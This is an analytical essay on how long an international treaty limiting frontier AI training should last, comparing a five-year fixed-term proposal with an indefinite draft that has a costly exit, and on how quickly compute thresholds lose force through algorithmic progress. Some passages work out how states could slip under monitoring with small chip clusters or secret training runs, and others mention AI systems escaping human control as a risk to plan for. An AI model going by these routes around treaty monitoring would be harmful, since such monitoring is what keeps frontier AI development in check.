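# Fixed term or indefinite duration for an international AI agreement

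## How a treaty ends, continues or changes

An international agreement to limit advanced AI would be a treaty in which states promise to keep development of the most capable AI systems below an agreed level. Governments have not yet concluded one. Researchers have published proposals and draft texts, but Finke (2026) observes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that they have worked mostly on the restrictions and paid little attention to how these would loosen or end.

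Drafters of an international AI agreement have two basic options for how long it lasts. A treaty with a *fixed term* ends on a stated date unless the parties extend it. A treaty of *indefinite duration* has no end date, although its parties may withdraw from it or agree to end it. New START, which limited US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had a fixed term of ten years that the parties could extend by up to five years, and it has expired. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no end date and is still in force.

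A common choice for the limit is a *compute threshold*, a ceiling on the number of arithmetic operations that a developer may use to train one AI model. The total, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), is a rough measure of the hardware and time used in training. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 400 trillion operations a second for thirty days perform about 10²⁵ operations. Much of the appeal of a compute threshold is that inspectors can compare the figure with things they can see, such as chips and electricity use. However, Finke notes that better training data and algorithms would keep improving the models that developers train under the ceiling. A threshold that seems strict when the treaty is signed will therefore hold back AI capability less as the years pass, and the parties may come to value the treaty very differently.

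### One disagreement under two clauses

Suppose states A and B sign a treaty promising not to train any model with more than 10²⁵ operations. Five years later, A wants to be free of the limit, but B wants to keep it.

If a treaty between A and B has a five-year term and continues only if both agree to extend it, A can end it by doing nothing. The obligation lapses on the end date, and A has broken no promise and owes B no explanation. B can offer A something in return for an extension, but it cannot extend the treaty alone. A holds a *veto on renewal*, the power to end a time-limited measure by refusing to extend it.

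Under indefinite duration, the treaty instead stays in force if A does nothing. A can ask B to agree to end it, but B can refuse. B therefore holds a *veto on termination*, the power to keep an open-ended measure in force by refusing to end it. B can also reject a higher ceiling if A proposes one. A's only remaining options are to withdraw, if the treaty permits it, or to breach the treaty.

A withdrawal clause narrows the difference between a fixed term and indefinite duration. If the indefinite treaty lets a party leave on a few months' notice, A can get out of either treaty without B's consent. But A has to leave the indefinite treaty openly. It must send a notice, usually state its reasons, and keep complying while B decides how to respond. How much this hurts A politically will vary by state and over time.

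### Expiry, withdrawal, termination and amendment

These events differ in which states have to act and in what happens to the treaty, though people often describe all of them as a treaty "ending" or "collapsing".

| Event | Who has to act | Effect on the treaty | Result if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | Nobody | Ends for every party on the stated date | The treaty ends |
| Withdrawal | One party, by notice | Ends for that party and stays in force among the others | The treaty continues |
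| Termination by consent | All parties together | Ends for every party | The treaty continues |
| Amendment | The parties that accept the change, unless the treaty has its own voting rule | Stays in force with a new text or new numbers | The treaty continues unchanged |

Withdrawal from a treaty between two states has the same practical effect as termination, because the remaining state has no other party to owe obligations to. A treaty with more parties can continue after one leaves, as the Paris Agreement on climate change has after the United States' withdrawal. An AI treaty could likewise remain legally in force after the leading AI state withdrew and still lose most of its purpose.

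Drafters can also combine the categories. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size and guns of warships, had a minimum term of about fourteen years. After that, according to Finke, any party could end the treaty for everyone by giving two years' notice, without needing a reason.

A large enough amendment can also have the same effect as termination. Raising a ceiling from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations still leaves a limit, but raising it far beyond what any developer could afford ends the restriction, even though the treaty remains in force.

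The last column of the table shows the default, which is what happens to the treaty if the parties take no decision by the deadline. This matters more than the label on the duration clause, because states often fail to decide, whether because they disagree, a government has just changed, or one of them gains from delay. Lawyers would class a five-year treaty as "fixed term" both if it continues unless a party objects and if it lapses without a unanimous vote, but inaction keeps the first kind in force and ends the second. An indefinite treaty with a three-month exit may also bind a reluctant state less firmly than a ten-year treaty with no exit. When reading a duration clause, it therefore helps to identify which party needs a decision to get its way, and which states must agree to that decision.

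### The rules that fill gaps in the text

International law has default rules for matters a treaty leaves out. The main collection is the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which entered into force in 1980 and has 119 parties, not including the United States. Some of its rules also bind states that have not joined, because they are customary law, which arises from the settled practice of states. Parties can override most of the rules by writing different terms into their own treaty.

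Article 54 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* allows a treaty to end under its own terms or, at any time, by the consent of all the parties. If all the parties want to leave, they can therefore do so whether the treaty has a fixed term or indefinite duration, and difficulty arises only when they disagree.

Under Article 56, a party may not withdraw from a treaty that has no clause on termination or withdrawal unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. Even then, the departing state must give at least twelve months' notice. Koremenos, in *The Continent of International Law*, therefore describes indefinite duration as the default of international law, and suggests that an end date can count as a deliberate departure from it. Yet in her random sample of treaties, the typical agreement has a finite term, and the average one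 includes a withdrawal clause.

Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties does not cover a fixed-term treaty with no withdrawal clause, because the treaty's end date is already a provision on termination. Under Article 42, a party may then leave only under the treaty's own terms or on a ground in the Convention. Parties to such a treaty can therefore have few ways to leave before the end date.

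Under Article 39, the parties may amend a treaty by agreement, so in a two-state treaty each can block any change. For treaties with more than two parties, Article 40 gives every party the right to take part in negotiating an amendment. The amended text does not bind a party that does not accept it, and the old text continues to govern relations with that party. Article 41 lets some of the parties change the treaty among themselves if the treaty does not prohibit this, the other parties keep their rights, and the change does not defeat the treaty's purpose.

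Under these rules, a single state can block any loosening of a compute threshold and can exempt itself from any tightening. If A, B and C have agreed on a limit of 10²⁵ operations, and A and B want to tighten it to 10²⁴ but C refuses, A and B can bind each other to the lower limit while C remains free to train up to the old one. If A and B instead want to loosen the limit to 10²⁶ and C refuses, they still owe C the old limit. Any training run above 10²⁵ would breach that obligation, so A and B could not lawfully use the higher limit they had agreed between themselves. To get a different outcome, the drafters of an AI treaty would have to write their own *amendment machinery*, meaning procedures for changing the text, annexes or numbers while the treaty stays in force.

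Under Article 70, unless the parties have agreed otherwise, they no longer have to perform a treaty once it ends, but any rights, obligations and legal situations already created by performing it remain. The same applies between a withdrawing state and each remaining party. In the example, A could start a larger training run the day after the treaty ended, but it would still be responsible for a secret run it had carried out the year before. Duties that should outlast the treaty, such as keeping inspection data confidential, are safest in a clause that expressly preserves them.

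### Why foreseeable progress does not release a party

Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a state to invoke a "fundamental change of circumstances" as a ground for leaving a treaty, but only under strict conditions. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the earlier circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the extent of the obligations they still have to perform. A state cannot rely on a change that its own breach caused.

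The International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabcíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997) shows how hard these conditions are to meet. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a joint system of dams and locks on the Danube, under a treaty with no termination clause. Hungary stopped work in 1989, after heavy criticism of the project at home, and in May 1992 it declared the treaty over with six days' notice. It cited political upheaval in the region, the project's falling profitability, advances in environmental knowledge and new environmental law.

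The judges held, by eleven votes to four, that Hungary's notice had not ended the treaty. They accepted that profits might have shrunk, but not by enough to transform the parties' obligations. They did not consider the new environmental knowledge "completely unforeseen", and noted that several articles of the treaty allowed the parties to take such developments into account. The court also held that the treaty had not ended because both states had broken it. The two governments could have ended it by agreement, but Czechoslovakia had consistently resisted. Because both states had joined the Vienna Convention only after 1977, the court applied the rule on changed circumstances as customary law, which suggests that a state outside the Convention would face much the same test.

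A plea based on better algorithms would probably fail on similar grounds. Negotiators who set a compute threshold know that the computation needed for a given capability will fall, and a procedure for revising the threshold would be written evidence that they knew. Algorithmic progress also leaves a party's duty unchanged. If the treaty forbids training above 10²⁵ operations on day one, it forbids the same thing five years later, although the limit may achieve less or require a party to give up more. A startling discovery might support a stronger plea, since the parties could argue that they foresaw only steady improvement, but they would still have to show that the discovery transformed their obligations.

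Finke suggests a more promising case for invoking Article 62, in which a state outside the treaty gains a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. This would at least affect the reason the members accepted restraint. But Finke recommends a withdrawal clause largely because of this possibility, and if the drafters provide for it, a member would find it difficult to argue later that it was unforeseen.

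The benefits a state has already received under a treaty can also weaken its case for leaving. In a fisheries dispute with the United Kingdom, Iceland appeared to argue that changes in the law of the sea had released it from an earlier commitment. The International Court of Justice answered that Iceland had already benefited from the agreement and had to meet its own obligations. Similar reasoning might apply to a state that had benefited from five years of its rival's restraint under an AI agreement.

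### The "extraordinary events" clause

Arms control negotiators usually replace these fallback rules with a clause that lets a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have endangered its "supreme interests". Finke finds this wording in START, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear arms, in New START, and in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which restricted defences against missiles. The Biological Weapons Convention and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons have similar clauses. Such clauses appear in treaties with and without a fixed term, so a party to a fixed-term treaty may be able to leave before the term ends.

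The clause is much easier to use than Article 62 because the withdrawing state judges for itself whether its supreme interests are at stake and need not show that nobody foresaw the events. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, President George W. Bush cited both the need for protection against terrorists and hostile states with missiles and the changes in the world since the Soviet collapse. State A in the example could cite a rival's progress or general advances in algorithms. Other governments may still contest the exit. Many parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty do not recognise the withdrawal North Korea announced in 2003.

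Withdrawal takes effect only after a *notice period*, during which the departing state must keep complying. The other parties can use the time to negotiate or prepare, and the departing state can change its mind, as North Korea did after its first notice in 1993. The period was three months in New START and six in START, and it is twelve in the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

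Finke recommends a four-month notice period for withdrawing from an AI treaty. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. If an outside state acquired enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and began to build a data centre for them, members who gave notice when construction started would be free of the limit by the time the outsider could begin the run. This notice period is sensible for members who need to leave quickly, but it seems riskier for a member that stays when the leading AI state leaves. The leader may already own the chips and the buildings, in which case it could start a larger run on the day its notice expired, and four months may not be long enough for anyone else to catch up.

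## What drafts of an AI agreement say about duration

As of late November 2026, no binding treaty limited how capable an AI system a state or company could build. China and the United States had begun to discuss AI risks, but they had published no commitment detailed enough to need a duration clause. Researchers have made more detailed proposals, and two of these differ widely on duration. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty of indefinite duration that a party could leave only by accepting severe consequences. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Finke recommends a five-year term and a much easier exit.

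### Where the talks stand

The Chinese and US governments held the first AI dialogue within their regular trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. The White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for Washington, said on 10 November that the two sides also expected to share practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

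The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump then announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but he gave no details of their content or of when the countries would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent also said that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. An oral understanding of this kind has no term and no notice period, so either government could drop it without telling the other.

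The Taiwanese newspaper UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the Chinese state media account 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian) expected the talks to cover a common grading of AI risks, incident reporting and a larger role for other countries. None of these would limit AI training. The account also argued that incident reporting needs deadlines and consequences for failing to report, which would at least require a written text. Scher and colleagues sketch a six-stage path to their own treaty, in which secure communication channels belong to the second stage and negotiations on training limits begin only in the third.

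The same two governments agreed a trade truce in October 2025 that is due to end on 10 January 2027, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). Negotiators on both sides are therefore used to short terms, but the truce is a weak comparison for an AI agreement. Tariffs that return when a truce lapses can be lifted a month later, whereas a training run during a gap in an AI agreement would produce a more capable model that would still exist after the agreement resumed.

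The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, adopted the *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law* in 2024. The convention requires states that ratify it to ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, but sets no ceiling on training. It has no end date, and under Article 35 a party may leave at any time, without giving reasons, on roughly three months' notice. Easy exit does little harm in a human rights convention because a state that leaves gains no great advantage over those that stay, whereas a state that left an agreement limiting compute could overtake the others.

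### An indefinite treaty with a costly exit

Scher and colleagues want to prevent artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their draft would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would carry out inspections.

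Article XV of the draft provides for indefinite duration. A party may withdraw on 12 months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk, which is the usual arms control wording. During that year it must help the inspectors certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves. It must hand over or permanently disable its equipment for making advanced chips and all the chip clusters that the agreement covers.

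Covered clusters include any group of chips with more capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares this to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. A state that left would therefore also lose the data centres that run its everyday AI services, which it could have kept using as a member. Even after leaving, it would face what the draft calls Protective Actions if there were credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. These begin with sanctions and could extend to cyber operations and military strikes on its AI facilities.

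Under these terms, a leading state could not start a larger training run on the day its withdrawal notice expired, because it would no longer have its chips.

However, this works only if the departing state cooperates. A government that withdraws in order to build superintelligence has little reason to destroy its chips first, and refusing would only mean breaking the treaty some months before leaving it. The Executive Council decides by consensus, so a departing United States or China might also block the council's response while it kept its seat. The other parties could still act, because the draft lets each of them take Protective Actions alone, subject to later review by the council. Enforcing the exit clause would therefore depend largely on their willingness to confront a nuclear-armed state.

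Scher and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, noting that sanctions did not stop North Korea's weapons programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They describe stronger measures that their draft leaves out. The United States and China could install switches that allow each to shut off the other's clusters permanently. States could require all new chips to have locks that need continuing approval from several countries, or they could put important data centres in third countries. Under any of these measures, a state would give up control of its hardware long before any decision to leave. That would make the exit terms far more credible, but it would probably also make the treaty much harder to sign.

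### Why the MIRI draft has no end date

The duration is indefinite because of uncertainty about *alignment*, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Scher and colleagues think alignment may take decades to solve. They accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but it might also be too short. World leaders would probably also want years to deal with other problems, including mass unemployment, misuse of AI and the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues argue that an agreement built for a long halt still leaves leaders free to choose a shorter one if the problems turn out to be easier than expected.

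That last argument holds only if the United States and China agree. Amendments need the consensus of the Executive Council, so each country could veto termination, while other parties could only make recommendations. If Chinese scientists concluded that alignment was solved and the US government disagreed, the halt would continue. Scher and colleagues consider this an advantage because it protects the agreement from short-term pressure to weaken it.

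The explanation of the draft also suggests conditions for lifting the restrictions, such as a years-long record of solving alignment problems, an established consensus that the methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. Article XV does not mention these conditions, so a party that believed they had all been met could not use the article to demand its release.

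They give a separate reason for the exit terms. If one country withdrew and raced to superintelligence, others might follow, so the agreement needs barriers to withdrawal. They chose a 12-month notice period to leave time to remove the departing state's chips and verify that they are gone. They hope that a departure other states could verify would reduce those states' need to attack. They cite the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has indefinite duration and a 90-day notice period, and the Outer Space Treaty, which requires one year's notice. They did not readily find a precedent for making a departing state give up its equipment.

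A sister version of the treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It has the same duration and exit terms. It also notes that a treaty with no end date can still collapse, as the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty did after the United States left in 2019. The MIRI draft supplements its indefinite duration with a review conference every three years and a quicker procedure for changing the thresholds.

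### Finke's conditions for loosening a limit

Finke assumes a similar compute threshold and asks what should have to happen before the parties raise it. The agreement could contain no condition for raising it. The parties could instead choose a date or rely on withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances. They could also wait for enough progress in preparing for AI risks, a period without serious AI incidents, or the creation of a joint global AI project. Finally, they could impose the limit now and specify the conditions later.

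Finke judges these seven options by four criteria. *Accuracy* is how well the condition tracks whether the risks have fallen. *Verifiability* is whether all parties can tell clearly when the condition has been met. *Preservation of sovereignty* is a state's freedom to leave if its own assessment changes, and *precedent* is the record of similar conditions in earlier treaties. Finke gives accuracy the most weight, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent.

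| Condition for loosening the limit | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Joint global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Enough progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
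| Conditions specified later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

A fixed time limit is easy to verify, but it does badly on accuracy because its end date is chosen years ahead, regardless of how safe AI will be by then, and because developers who expect the agreement to lapse can prepare for that date.

Progress in preparedness is the only option with a high grade for accuracy, but it is hard to turn into a test. Finke describes an experiment in which well-rewarded testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers. They succeeded on many of the test cases, but no tester succeeded on all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people found strategies that worked across the test cases within five days. A treaty that raised its limit because of the first result would have done so too early.

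A council of experts could judge preparedness instead, but the parties would have to decide what to ask it. If they ask for the overall likelihood of catastrophe, a government may disagree with the council about which risks matter or how cautious to be. A narrower question, such as whether researchers have solved a list of technical problems, leaves less room for such disputes but may miss risks not on the list.

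Some of the other conditions would let individual parties keep the limit in place. A state that opposed loosening could stage AI incidents to restart the waiting period. If loosening required a global AI project that included a particular country, that country could keep the limit in place by staying out, which amounts to a veto on termination.

The grades are one researcher's judgements, made without a scoring method, and are not entirely consistent. Finke's text rates the precedent for having no condition as low, while the table rates it as medium. The appendix on past treaties also contains errors. It gives the Non-Proliferation Treaty a six-month notice period, but Article X sets three months. It puts Japan's notice under the Washington Naval Treaty at the end of a 24-year period, but Japan gave notice in December 1934, nearly thirteen years after the treaty was signed, because the parties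 could give notice two years before the minimum term ran out at the end of 1936. It also implies that a 2002 treaty replaced START, which ran its full fifteen years and expired in December 2009. These problems don't undermine the argument about AI, but they make the precedent column less reliable than the others.

### Five years, then perhaps two more

The recommendation combines a fixed term with conditions that the parties specify later. A compute threshold would apply from the start. During the first five years the parties would set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the threshold. Those conditions would have to address preparedness for catastrophic misuse, catastrophic effects on society and AI systems that escape human control. If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Any party could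 withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice.

Finke takes the two-stage structure from the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. That treaty committed its parties to research but not to binding emissions cuts, which the Montreal Protocol added two years later. AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thinned, so Finke reverses the order and imposes the restrictions first. A few years under the limit would also show how restrictions affect safety research, which might help the organisation write better conditions.

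The parties themselves must approve the conditions, because some governments worry about AI more than others and an organisation acting alone might set conditions too strict or too lax. Since the parties may not all agree, Finke also suggests that the agreement could name a smaller group of states whose consent is enough. The choice of those states would then matter more than the length of the term.

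Finke does not say how many votes an extension needs, or whether the parties could extend a second time after year seven. It is also unclear how long the second stage lasts. If the parties accept a set of conditions in year four and researchers need another twenty years to satisfy them, the threshold would presumably stay in force until then, which would turn an agreement with a five-year term into one of indefinite duration.

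The four-month notice period is fairly short by historical standards, and Finke places it at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in an earlier study of withdrawal clauses. Finke assumes that NATO members and China sign while some states with weaker AI industries stay outside. If none of those outsiders could realistically build frontier AI, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause. The parties would then have a fixed term with no early exit, which would bind them more tightly in the first five years than the MIRI draft would on paper.

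### What happens when the parties disagree

The two proposals differ most when safety research is slow and one party loses patience. If nobody has solved alignment seven years after signing and the leading AI state wants to go ahead anyway, the limit remains under the MIRI terms until that state gives a year's notice and surrenders its chips. Under Finke's terms, the state can refuse any further extension. The limit then lapses, and the state faces no consequence beyond the reaction of other governments.

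Finke would defend the weaker terms by saying that states have to accept the treaty first. Governments may revise their views of AI quickly, and are likely to prefer an agreement with a plausible way out. If it constrains them too much, they are more likely to violate it, especially where no state can switch off another's hardware. Finke expects governments that believe more strongly in large-scale AI risk to care less about sovereignty. The MIRI draft suits governments already convinced that superintelligence built too early could kill everyone, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not exist today. A government that is merely worried would find five years easier to accept, but it would also get a weaker guarantee from everyone else.

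Other proposals deal mostly with the restriction itself. Miotti and Wasil's *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2023) centres on a ban on AI development above an agreed level of computation. In *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Scholefield, Martin and Barten propose a conditional treaty, under which development above a compute threshold would need close oversight and a network of AI safety institutes could pause it if the risks were unacceptable. The start of a pause would then depend on auditors' findings, whatever the treaty's term.

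At the World Economic Forum in 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind also favoured a slower pace, Finke reports, but were concerned about whether an international agreement was feasible. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that calls for coordination within the industry and global cooperation. Companies already set conditions for releasing a model, and Finke would like them to develop these into conditions that would be sufficient for relaxing an international limit. Negotiators could then write those conditions into a duration clause, where they would be more informative than a date.

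The table compares the terms of the two proposals with those of the Council of Europe convention.

| Text | Term | Extension rule | Exit notice | Review interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Indefinite | None needed | 12 months, with surrender of chip clusters | Three years |
| Finke | Five years | Two years if the parties agree; silent on the voting rule and on further extensions | Four months | Silent |
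| Council of Europe convention | Indefinite | None needed | About three months | No fixed interval |

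## How quickly compute limits and capability definitions go out of date

The MIRI draft schedules a review every three years, and Finke's terms could leave the first threshold unchanged for five years. Whether these intervals are short or long depends on how fast a fixed compute threshold loses its effect.

### The arithmetic of a fixed limit

*Algorithmic efficiency*, written g here, is the factor by which the compute needed for a given AI capability falls each year. If g is 3, a model that would take 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 3 × 10²⁴ next year and 10²⁴ the year after.

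Suppose a treaty limits training to C operations, and training efficiency grows by a factor of g each year. A developer who trains at the limit t years later gets a model that would have needed C × gᵗ operations in the year the treaty began. That figure is the limit's start-year equivalent. The limit has loosened by a factor of d when gᵗ = d, which happens after t = ln d / ln g years.

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, 20 times the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴. The start-year equivalent of that limit reaches GPT-4's figure after about 2.7 years if g is 3, 1.7 years if g is 6, and nine months if g is 60. GPT-4 is only a measure of scale here, because OpenAI trained it with 2022 methods and a run of the same size with today's methods would produce a much better model.

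A smaller gap closes sooner. Scher and colleagues note that many recent near-frontier models are only slightly above the limit they propose, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek released the model in January 2025. Even if g is only 3, this fourfold gap closes in 15 months, so by the spring of 2026 a developer could probably have matched DeepSeek-R1 without exceeding the limit.

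Unmonitored training becomes more powerful in the same way. The MIRI draft requires no approval or monitoring for runs below 10²² operations, a hundredth of its limit. A run just under that threshold would match a start-year run of 10²⁴ operations after about 4.2 years if g is 3, or 2.6 years if g is 6. Secret runs could reach that level sooner. The draft leaves groups of up to 16 H100 chips outside monitored data centres. Sixteen of these chips could perform about 2 × 10²³ operations in a year if each sustained 400 trillion a second. A year of training on them would be worth 10²⁴ start-year operations after 18 months if g is 3, or 11 months if g is 6.

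### Estimates of algorithmic efficiency

To estimate g, researchers need each model's training compute, capability and release date. Developers often keep training compute secret. Capability is hard to track over many years because models soon get close to full marks on any single test.

The figure of about 3 a year comes from a 2024 paper led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. It covers only pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports the 2024 paper's finding that the required compute halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a factor of 2.7 a year, with a range of roughly 1.8 to 6.3.

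Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, reached a higher figure of about 6. They used the results of 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. Then they measured how much capability rises with extra compute in three families of Meta's Llama models, in which models of different sizes share the same training recipe. They subtracted this effect from the rise in frontier models' scores and attributed the rest to better algorithms and data, which they estimated cut the compute needed to reach a given capability about sixfold each year.

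Their range is wide, from 1 to 50, because the second step relies on only twelve models. Two of the three Llama families imply a g of 4 or 5, and the third implies 20. The same calculation suggests that if training compute stopped growing, capability would still rise by about 0.3 points a year, compared with 0.55 at the actual frontier. On these figures, freezing the size of training runs would slow progress by a little under half.

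The highest estimates are in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match what a larger model has already achieved. For each capability level it studies, the analysis draws a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold a year on a weighted average of the lines. Aaron Scher, who wrote the analysis and co-wrote the draft treaty, gives an overall estimate of 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

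Some of the lines are based on very few models, and one falls 30,000-fold a year. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, a critic argued that such results showed that the method was unreliable and blamed two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Scher removed both, which lowered the weighted average to 44 and left the median at 16. The critic withdrew the specific claim but still thought the method exaggerated progress, partly because developers increasingly train models to do well on tests. Even so, the critic expected the compute needed to match one recent DeepSeek model to fall about 13-fold in a year.

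Catch-up progress better indicates how long a limit would keep developers from capabilities that larger models already have. Part of it comes from *distillation*, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that distillation does not give small models capabilities beyond those of the larger models. A limit set below the current frontier may therefore become less restrictive very quickly until permitted models catch up with the best existing ones, and more slowly afterwards.

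Newer work has not settled how quickly better methods make compute more effective. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. They found that methods shared across the industry made compute 7.5 times more effective between the first and last parts of that period, or about 3.5 times a year. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach one fixed and fairly low test score fell 50-fold, or at least sixfold a year.

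Tadepalli's October 2026 paper combines four earlier estimates into a g of about 2.5. Half of the weight goes to the compute needed to run a model, so the figure applies only indirectly to a limit on training. The table shows how long a limit would take to loosen tenfold under each of the main estimates.

| Source | Yearly factor g | Range | Time to loosen tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5 | 1.5 to 7.5 | 2.5 years |
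| Ho's 2024 paper, pretraining only | 3 | 1.8 to 6.3 | 2.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 1 to 50 | 15 months |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 2 to 50 | 1 year |
| MIRI, overall estimate | 20 | 2 to 200 | 9 months |

Epoch AI's figure is one researcher's best guess after reviewing most of the other work, and it includes the later stages of training. Across its range, a fixed compute limit could become ten times looser in anywhere from seven months to 3.3 years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a narrower range, a factor of 2 to 6 a year, based on a 2024 study.

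A FLOP limit is also imprecise on the day it takes effect. After controlling for release date and developer, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. If g is 6, that gap equals about two years of progress.

### Whether these rates would hold under a treaty

Researchers measured all of these rates while developers were free to study algorithms and were training ever larger models. An agreement could change both conditions.

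Some improvements save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared transformers, the design behind today's language models, with an older type of network. The older networks needed about 8 times as much compute as transformers to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. By Tadepalli's account of this research, the total gain between 2012 and 2023 was nearly 7,000-fold, but only about a 2.6-fold gain was independent of scale. Much of the measured progress may therefore have come from moving to larger runs, which a compute limit would stop.

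Epoch AI calculates from the same research that g would be about 2.2 for runs of around 10²³ operations, which is not far below the MIRI limit. At that rate, a limit would take nearly three years to loosen tenfold. But the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ operations, so this figure depends on extrapolating their results across five orders of magnitude. The experiments also left out the later stages of training. Epoch AI notes that models have recently improved without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

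A ban on algorithmic research would probably lower g further. The MIRI draft contains one, and Barnett (2026), another co-author of the draft, argues in *The Closing Window* that governments would need some restriction on research to hold back AI for more than a few months. Barnett accepts that such a restriction would be hard to verify. Researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and a state may not let inspectors into its classified programmes. A ban on new algorithms would also leave developers free to improve their training data unless it covered that work too.

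AI systems that do AI research could instead raise g. In Tadepalli's model, progress keeps accelerating without more chips or staff only if the share of research tasks that AI can do and the amount of research that each unit of compute yields both grow fast enough. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. The formula for a loosening limit assumes a constant g, so it would overestimate waiting times if progress accelerated in this way.

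### Capability gained when a model is used

A training limit covers the operations used to make a model but not those used to run it. This mattered little when models answered at once. *Reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering, can use far more compute on a single question and often do better as a result. One participant in the discussion of the MIRI estimate pointed out that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 50 on a widely used index with extended reasoning and 41 without it.

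Epoch AI lists an estimate that early reasoning models brought roughly a tenfold gain in efficiency on science and mathematics tests. A second gain of that size after a treaty took effect would multiply the start-year equivalent of its limit by ten. With g at 3, the start-year equivalent of the 10²⁴-operation limit would then reach GPT-4's training compute after about eight months instead of 2.7 years.

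Developers can also trade training compute for the compute used to run a model. Tadepalli cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times more training compute can cut the compute needed to run a model about tenfold. If the trade works equally well in reverse, a developer at the training limit could make up for a good deal of forbidden training by using more compute each time the model runs.

Barnett treats this as a possible reason to monitor how states use their chips as well as how they train models. The gap may be manageable if dangerous performance needs so much compute that only large, already monitored data centres can supply it, but it would be much harder to manage if a small cluster were enough. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

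### Capability definitions

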